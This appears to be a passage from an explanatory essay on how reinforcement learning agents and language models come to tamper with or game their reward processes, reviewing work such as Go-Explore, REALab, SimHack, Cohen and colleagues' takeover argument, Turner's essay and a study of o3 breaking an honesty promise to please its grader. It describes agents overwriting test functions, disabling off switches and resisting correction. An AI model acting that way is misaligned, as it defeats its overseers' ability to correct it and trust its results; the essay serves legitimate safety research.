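| It explores only for information that the next step can give | It may never learn |
| It assumes the chest holds treasure until it knows otherwise | At most N |
| It acts on a randomly drawn but plausible set of values in each episode | About 2N on average |

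When N is 50, random actions would take about 10¹⁵ episodes, while the last two methods would take at most about 100. The small penalty also leads a diver that relies on random actions to learn to favour going left.

The method in the last row doesn't need a model of the environment. Before each episode, the agent refits its value estimates to a randomly altered copy of its past experience, then acts on them for the whole episode. Estimates based on little experience vary the most, so in some episodes the agent overestimates an unfamiliar route and follows it to the end. An agent would follow a penalised corridor to a reward switch in the same way. Better exploration therefore removes some of the protection that a long sequence of actions provides against tampering, even if the agent knows nothing about its reward process.

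Go-Explore goes further by recording the places the agent has reached, grouping similar ones together. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, argue that most exploration methods have two weaknesses. They lose track of promising places ("detachment"), and their random moves take the agent off course on the way back to them ("derailment"). The settled agent above has only a 1.4% chance of following a 100-step route without departing from it. Go-Explore repeatedly picks a recorded place, returns to it without exploring, and explores from there.

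In one test of Go-Explore, a simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and put it on a particular shelf, with no reward for anything else. PPO received no reward in a billion frames of training. An agent with a bonus for reaching unfamiliar places also found no reward in the same number of frames, and it discovered only a fraction of the places that Go-Explore had found with a fiftieth of the experience. After further training on Go-Explore's successful attempts, the arm placed the object correctly in 99% of trials.

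On the six-action switch, returning to the furthest stage reached and trying the next action would take about 30 attempts, the same as with a reward at every stage. This works only if the agent can tell the stages apart. If the sequence leaves no visible trace until it is complete, as may happen with a software bug, the agent has no intermediate stage to store.

Ecoffet and colleagues note that detailed rewards are a common cause of reward hacking, which is a reason to reward only the finished task. But an agent needs stronger exploration to learn from such a sparse reward, and stronger exploration can also find better-hidden ways to tamper.

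### What brings tampering within reach

The number of unlikely actions a real system would need to tamper depends on its design. *REALab* lists several factors that affect how likely tampering is, including the agent's capability and the size of its actions. If one of 50 instructions to a lower-level controller carried out a whole ten-action sequence, a random search would find the sequence in 50 tries on average instead of 9.8 million.

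Blind search also finds a way to tamper sooner when the task overlaps with the reward process. A person who supervises a robot through conversation is easier to influence by accident than one who watches it move boxes. Uesato and colleagues' agents hardly needed to search, because the reward blocks stood among the apples.

*REALab* reports no measurements for this factor. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) report some for a related problem. They trained a small language model on scores from a judge and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had a certain irrelevant feature, such as praising itself. This is gaming rather than tampering, because the model exploited a biased judge without interfering with it.

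Wang and colleagues measured overlap with an odds ratio, which is the odds that a good answer has the feature divided by the odds that a poor answer has it. On an instruction-following task, self-praise had a ratio of 0.53, and the model began to exploit it at about training step 478. A required format had a ratio of 0.86, and the model began to exploit it at step 301. Certain favoured words had a ratio of 1.09, and exploitation began at step 116. Three settings on a medical task followed much the same pattern, with exploitation beginning between steps 68 and 460. In two other settings the exploit never appeared, which they attribute to the rarity of the feature. Eight settings are not many, but the results suggest that training finds an exploit sooner when the feature is more strongly associated with good answers.

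Tampering is more valuable when its effects last. With a discount factor of 0.99, an extra 20 on REALab's reward reading is worth 20 if it comes once and 20/(1 − 0.99) = 2,000 if it comes at every step from then on. In the corridor, a switch that gave a reward of 100 on each of ten steps would raise the average gain from −0.2 to 1,000/125 − 1 = 7, ignoring discounting. The agent would then have a reason to keep entering the corridor before it had learned any of the sequence.

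Designers can also keep the reward process physically separate from the agent, or train only on experience collected beforehand, so that the agent's actions can't affect the feedback it learns from. *REALab* expects developers to alternate between collecting data and training in practice, which would again give the agent some influence over that feedback.

### Parallel runs and harm that cannot be undone

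Running parallel copies of an agent collects many more steps in the same time, although it doesn't make a rare sequence more likely at each step. Uesato and colleagues used 80 copies, each of which took only about 1.25 million steps. When the copies share what they learn, one copy's chance discovery can change the behaviour of all of them.

Doing several separate training runs also raises the risk. If one run has a 38% chance of meeting a four-departure sequence, the chance that at least one of ten runs meets it is 99%. A developer who then keeps the agent with the highest observed reward could select one that learned to tamper.

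Language-model training also samples many attempts at once. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming problems. In one of their two setups, a model could tamper with the reward process by writing its own version of the function that tests its code. They defined the onset of hacking as the first training step at which the model cheated in at least half of its attempts. Sampling more attempts per problem could lead to an earlier onset, which they attribute to the greater chance of sampling a rare exploit.

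The arithmetic supports their explanation. If a model cheats in one attempt out of 1,000, 1.6% of groups of 16 attempts contain a cheat, compared with 6.2% of groups of 64. Under GRPO, the training method they used, a cheating attempt that is the only success in its group has about half as much weight in the average update for a group of 64 as for a group of 16, but groups of 64 are almost four times as likely to contain such an attempt.

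How often a model cheated before training only partly explained how long it took to reach the onset, since some models that cheated more often took longer. Repeated runs of the same setup also varied considerably. When Deng and colleagues used five runs to predict the median onset of five others, the average error was 24%.

Trial and error needs repetition, so harm that can't be undone may stop the search. Suppose each attempt has a probability p of finding the switch and a probability q of wrecking the robot. The chance that the robot finds the switch before being wrecked is about p/(p + q). For the six-action sequence, p is 1/15,625. The chance is then only 0.6% if one attempt in 100 wrecks the robot, and 39% if one in 10,000 does.

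This protection disappears in a simulator, where wrecking the robot only ends the episode. Go-Explore can restore a saved state and try again from just before the failure. An agent trained this way could carry out the finished sequence in the real world on its first attempt.

Rare tampering can also do damage even if the agent learns nothing from it. A settled agent that makes four particular departures once in 100 million steps will probably not learn to repeat them, but if they break a sensor, the sensor stays broken.

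## Whether experience of tampering can replace a model of the reward process

An agent that searches blindly can find only the tampering it happens to carry out, whereas an agent that forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from could work out how to tamper beforehand. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that, under a few assumptions, a sufficiently advanced agent of the second kind would probably tamper.

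### Two explanations for the same reward

In a simplified version of their example, a screen shows a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how well things are going in the world. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent has to learn what earns reward, and two explanations fit all its experience. The reward may depend on the state of the world, as the designers intended, or on whatever number the camera reads.

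Both explanations predict the same rewards until something comes between the screen and the camera. The agent can therefore test them by holding up a sheet of paper with a 1 on it when things are going badly. It will receive a reward of 1, because the computer passes on whatever the camera reads. Cohen and colleagues point out that no observation can refute the idea that the sending of the reward itself satisfied the designers.

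The agent doesn't have to think the camera explanation likely for the test to be worthwhile. Suppose honest work earns 0.8 per step, the paper would earn 1 per step if the camera explanation is right, and the discount factor is 0.99. Honest work is then worth 0.8/(1 − 0.99) = 80 in total, and holding up the paper forever is worth 100. If the camera explanation is wrong, the test wastes one step and costs 0.8. An agent that gives the camera explanation a probability p gains from the test if

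20p > 0.8(1 − p),

which holds for any p above about 4%.

The table sets out the premises of the argument and what each one requires of the agent:

| Premise | Does the agent need hypotheses about the source of its reward? | Does it need a model of itself? |
|---|---|---|
| It forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as people do | Yes, including the camera explanation | No |
| It plans under uncertainty and weighs the costs and benefits of learning more | Yes, to see what a test could reveal | No |
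| It has no strong built-in bias toward the explanation that the designers intended | Yes, since the bias would be between such hypotheses | No |
| Testing the explanations costs little, whichever is right | Yes, to estimate the cost | No |
| With enough possible actions, some way to intervene probably exists | No, this is about the world | No |
| It can probably defeat weaker opponents who try to stop it, if winning is possible | Yes, to foresee which interference would lower its reward | Only if it has to protect its own hardware or program |

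So most of the argument depends on the agent having a model of the reward process, and little of it on the agent having a self-model. The agent has to predict which rewards follow which actions, but it doesn't have to know that it is a program or how its learning algorithm works.

A Q-learning agent with a table of values doesn't meet the first premise, because it forms no hypotheses. The premise about actions also doesn't hold on many of the small boards. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?*, a summary of the argument, notes that this premise fails for a system with only restricted actions, but that internet access could make many complex actions possible.

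The final premise leads to a much stronger conclusion than any of the experiments support. In an article that The Decoder republished, the researchers conclude that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. An agent that had secured its reward would still gain by making it more secure, and people might get in the way. This behavior goes far beyond staying in a bucket, and it requires an agent that can predict what people will do.

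### Incentives without a learner

Everitt and colleagues' causal diagrams show when an optimiser would gain by tampering, but not how an agent that starts out ignorant would come to tamper. Cohen and colleagues partly explain this for an agent that plans with hypotheses. Neither analysis predicts what a model-free learner will find in limited training.

The incentive analysis shows that a model of the reward process can also keep an agent from tampering. Suppose a planner on the rocks-and-diamonds board predicts the results of each plan but scores them with the current reward function. It may foresee that stepping on a number square would make rocks valuable later, but rocks are still worth −1 under the current function, so it gains nothing from the change. Everitt and colleagues propose this design as a remedy for tampering with the reward function.

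The remedy has a side effect if the planner also models its own future behaviour. It may foresee that it will collect rocks after the rule changes, and protect the current rule to prevent this, even from a user who wants to correct it.

### Reward reinforces what has happened

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that trained agents mostly won't pursue reward for its own sake. Reward changes an agent by making certain actions more likely in certain situations. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting trash in a can. The robot's network was processing trash, cans and arm movements when the reward arrived, so training strengthens those computations and doesn't automatically create a tendency to seek the button.

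Turner asks why the robot would press the button if it later learned that the button produces its reward. Nothing in its training has reinforced doing things for the sake of the button. One could just as well worry that a robot trained in a room with blue walls had learned to seek blue walls.

Turner argues that this is consistent with the theorems guaranteeing that some reinforcement learning methods end up with the best policy for the reward, because the guarantees need conditions that real agents don't meet. Value iteration, for example, is a planning method that starts with a model of where every action leads. A large reward on the other side of the world raises the values of neighbouring situations, then of their neighbours, until the agent sets off to collect it. Q-learning has no such model, and its guarantee requires the agent to keep trying every action in every situation, which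 would soon destroy a real robot.

The underlying point about experience has a simple mathematical form. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, to track how traits spread during reinforcement learning. Suppose an update multiplies the probability of each action a by w(a), where the average of w is 1 because the probabilities must still add up to 1. Let z(a) be 1 if the action shows the trait and 0 if it doesn't. The change in how often the trait appears is

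E[wz] − E[z] = E[wz] − E[w]E[z] = Cov(w, z).

If the trait is tampering and one action in 100 shows it, an update that makes that action 1.2 times as likely raises the share of tampering actions from 1% to 1.2%. If no available action shows the trait, z is always 0, so the covariance is also 0, however large the reward for tampering would have been.

The same formula shows how a trait can spread without causing reward. In one simulation, a policy with a fixed set of actions was rewarded only for a hidden quality of each action. A separate trait became more common when it correlated positively with that quality and less common when it correlated negatively. A habit of thinking about reward could therefore spread just because it tends to accompany successful behaviour.

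Turner later added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods such as PPO. This removes much of the apparent conflict with Cohen and colleagues, whose agent plans and treats reward as information about its goal. They still disagree about how an agent would use knowledge of the reward process. Cohen and colleagues' agent uses it to get reward, while Turner expects an agent trained to put away trash to use it to avoid the button, because pressing the button would change the agent so that it no longer puts away trash.

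A system that has a model of the reward process therefore won't necessarily tamper with that process, and a system without such a model can still do so.

### Exploration and generalisation as replies

The most direct objection is that an agent may press the button while exploring. Turner accepts that this would make the agent more likely to press it again, and recommends keeping the button away until the agent can model the effects of pressing it. That advice is reasonable when designers know about the button, but Klissarov and colleagues didn't know that a NetHack character could pass the Oracle check by hallucinating, so they had no reason to keep hallucinogens away from their agent.

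Sometimes there is no separate button to remove. Critics of the essay replied that an agent will learn the task instead of reward only if the two match almost perfectly in practice. When people judge the results, an agent may nearly always score slightly higher by working out what they will approve of than by trying to do the task. Suppose the approval strategy starts a thousand times rarer than the task strategy, but each round of training raises its relative frequency by 2%. It catches up after about 350 rounds, since 1.02^350 is roughly 1,000. Real training is less regular, and the extra reasoning may have drawbacks that cancel a small advantage.

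Turner answers a more general version of this objection, that training selects for high reward and so must produce reward-seekers. If the agent receives reward only when it reaches a red goal, the same training also selects for reaching goals and for reaching red things. This is a good answer when the agent gets reward only by doing the task. On the tomato board, the agent could also get reward by entering the bucket, which did not accomplish the task, and training selected for entering the bucket.

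An agent that could foresee the effects of tampering might avoid the experience that would teach it to tamper. Turner compares the button to an addictive drug, which many people never try because they can predict what it would do to them. But this foresight requires a self-model, meaning a model of how reward changes the agent's own later behaviour. Rainbow and A2C had no such model, and nothing kept them from trying the bucket.

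The other main reply is that neural networks generalise, so an agent doesn't need experience of the exact action. Turner, making a different point, describes someone who already runs from wolves, is frightened by a bear, and learns to run from large furry animals in general. Similarly, an agent that gained reward by covering one camera may cover a similar-looking camera it has never encountered.

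Generalisation can also lead an agent to tamper for the first time. In REALab, the skills that agents learned for collecting apples also brought them into contact with the reward blocks. The fact that an agent has never tampered is therefore less reassuring if it uses a neural network than if it uses a table, because each value in a table changes only through experience of that action or of what follows it.

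### What a model makes possible

The clearest advantage of an accurate model is that the agent can tamper successfully on its first attempt, with no experience of tampering. The two-action learner that had long done only the task needed seven tries before it preferred tampering, and the NetHack agent needed far more experience. The advantage matters most when tampering is possible only once, or only outside training.

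A model of the reward process also helps when the mechanism changes. Suppose an agent has learned the six-action sequence that operates a reward switch, and someone replaces the whole sequence. An agent that searches at random has to start its long search again. An agent that understands how the switch works could use the new sequence immediately if it can read the sequence in a document or in the switch's program.

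It is harder for an agent to learn from experience to protect a means of tampering before someone removes it. In Langlois and Everitt's experiment, an agent with no model of the supervisor learned to press a button that disabled its off switch. It could learn this because the supervisor stopped it many times and the environment reset after each episode. But if an operator permanently removes a means of tampering, the agent experiences the loss once and has no later chance to prevent it. A planner could foresee the removal and act before it happened.

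The last difference between blind search and planning appears when an agent must lose reward before it can tamper. In the corridor where entering lost the agent 1 unit of reward and the switch it led to gave 100, an agent that moved at random might learn to stay out. An agent that thinks it knows the sequence should enter if its guess has more than a 1% chance of being right. This loss therefore protects a reward process much better against blind search than against a planner.

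Each of these advantages depends on an accurate model of the reward process. Someone who misunderstands a camera may cover the wrong lens, much as Çağatan and Zhao's language models mistook water for the goal.

### Moving the switch and changing what it pays

Successful tampering looks the same whether the agent learned it by repetition or worked it out. Psychologists face a similar problem with animals and use outcome devaluation to study it. In a typical experiment, a rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then takes the lever away and makes the food less attractive, for instance by letting the rat eat its fill or by pairing the food with illness. When the rat gets the lever back, pressing it delivers nothing, so the rat can't learn anything new about what pressing brings.

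If the rat presses less from the start, it must be using some knowledge of which food the lever produced. If it presses as much as before, the pressing is probably a habit. Longer training often makes rats less sensitive to the change, so the same animal can go from using that knowledge to pressing out of habit.

A two-action agent that has learned to tamper shows why the test works. Its table gives tampering a value of 2 and the task a value of 1. If the reward for tampering drops to 0 but the agent hasn't tampered since the change, its table stays the same, so it still chooses to tamper. If it is allowed to keep learning, with a learning rate of 0.1, it must tamper seven more times before the value of tampering falls below 1. A planner that has learned about the change some other way can switch to the task immediately.

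On the tomato board, an experimenter could first train an agent to use the bucket, then teach it in a separate field without a bucket that tomatoes that look watered now reduce its reward. The experimenter would then return the agent to the original field and switch off learning. An agent with a table of values would still walk to the bucket, because the values along that route would not have changed. An agent that had learned that the bucket makes tomatoes look watered could avoid it.

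To test the other half of the agent's knowledge, the experimenter moves the bucket and sees whether the agent follows it. Agents have failed tests like this with ordinary goals. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game but learned to run to the right instead. The two behaviors looked the same as long as the coin was in its usual place.

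Neither test is conclusive by itself. An agent might follow the bucket because it has learned to approach the symbol O, just as the NetHack agent could find a yellow mold in a newly generated dungeon without knowing how the Oracle check worked. Combining several tests would separate these possibilities better:

| Test, with learning switched off | Agent that repeats a route | Agent that approaches the symbol | Agent that models the reward process and seeks reward |
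|---|---|---|---|
| The bucket moves | It goes to the old place | It follows the bucket | It follows the bucket |
| Tomatoes that look watered now cost reward, as the agent learned elsewhere | It goes to the bucket | It goes to the bucket | It avoids the bucket |
| A new device has the same effect, which the agent has seen but never used | It ignores the device | It ignores the device | It may use the device |

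Some model-free agents would pass the devaluation test. The agent on Everitt, Kumar and Hutter's word-puzzle board, which had separate values for rocks and diamonds, could change its behaviour without new experience if the rule switched from rewarding one to rewarding the other. Those values reflected which outcome each action led to, so the agent would still have to learn new ones if someone moved the rocks. A network might also pass by generalising from similar inputs, since the view from inside the bucket looks like a field of watered tomatoes. The test with the new device is therefore the hardest of the three to pass without a model.

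None of the tampering experiments on these boards included the full set. Klissarov and colleagues changed the reward for hallucinating in NetHack, but their agent learned the new version of the task through further training. This shows that an agent can adapt, but a model-free learner can also do that by trial and error.

### Changing what a language model believes about its grader

"Model-free" describes the learning algorithm, and a network trained by such an algorithm may still contain a model of its reward process. PPO and GRPO adjust the network's existing computations, and a language model's earlier training data usually includes much about tests, graders and reinforcement learning. If reasoning about the grader leads to higher reward, a model-free algorithm can strengthen that reasoning even though the algorithm itself has no model of the grader.

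Højmark and colleagues measured this with a method much like outcome devaluation. They define reward-seeking as how much a model represents its grader, the process that scores its outputs, and acts on what it believes the grader rewards, so a model that gets high reward purely from habit doesn't count. They trained two copies of the same model on separate sets of invented documents that made opposite claims about what the grader preferred, then compared the copies' behaviour.

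In one test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could complete a coding task only by breaking the promise. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded completing tasks and an OpenAI leadership that preferred honesty. The other set reversed the two. The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 model from an early and a late stage of a reinforcement learning run without safety training:

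| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, with each figure based on about 300 attempts. The late version changed its behaviour to suit its new beliefs without being rewarded for doing so, which a stored habit can't easily explain.

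Other tests used harmless preferences, such as which of two equivalent ways of writing a loop the grader liked. Across 14 coding evaluations, the late versions sided with the grader more than the early ones. When the documents described a conflict between two parties other than the grader, the late versions differed comparatively little from the early ones. So the models had not simply become more responsive to everything in the documents.

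The method relies on training because a model might not believe such claims in its prompt, or might recognise a test and do what it thought the evaluator wanted. Some models also mentioned the grader openly. In one transcript, which the researchers picked as an example, the model ignored the user's request for an odd number when the accompanying data showed that a grader rewarded even ones.

This is good evidence that the late version of o3 used beliefs about its grader, but it isn't evidence of tampering, because breaking a promise to please a grader leaves the grader intact. The definition also doesn't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to avoid being modified. The second would need a self-model as well.

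### Whether varied training makes reward-seeking general

Training on many different tasks might turn particular habits into general reward-seeking. If 10,000 updates are spread evenly over 100 tasks, a habit that works on only one task can be reinforced at most 100 times, while a strategy that works on all of them can be reinforced up to 10,000 times. Turner allows for this possibility in the 2022 essay, but notes that broad training also favours agents that simply do the rewarded activities. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking that starts out rarer can still win out if training is varied enough. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, gives a mathematical framework for the pressures that make traits spread. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments,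 such as seeking reward.

Højmark and colleagues found results that fit this prediction, but they didn't test it, since they followed a single o3 run and did not compare more varied training with less. They also studied gpt-oss-120b, an open model, and found that training it to cheat on tests raised its average shift toward the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points. Practice at one kind of cheating seemed to make that model more sensitive to graders in general. However, vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the method on versions of Olmo 3, another open model, from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such increase in reward-seeking.
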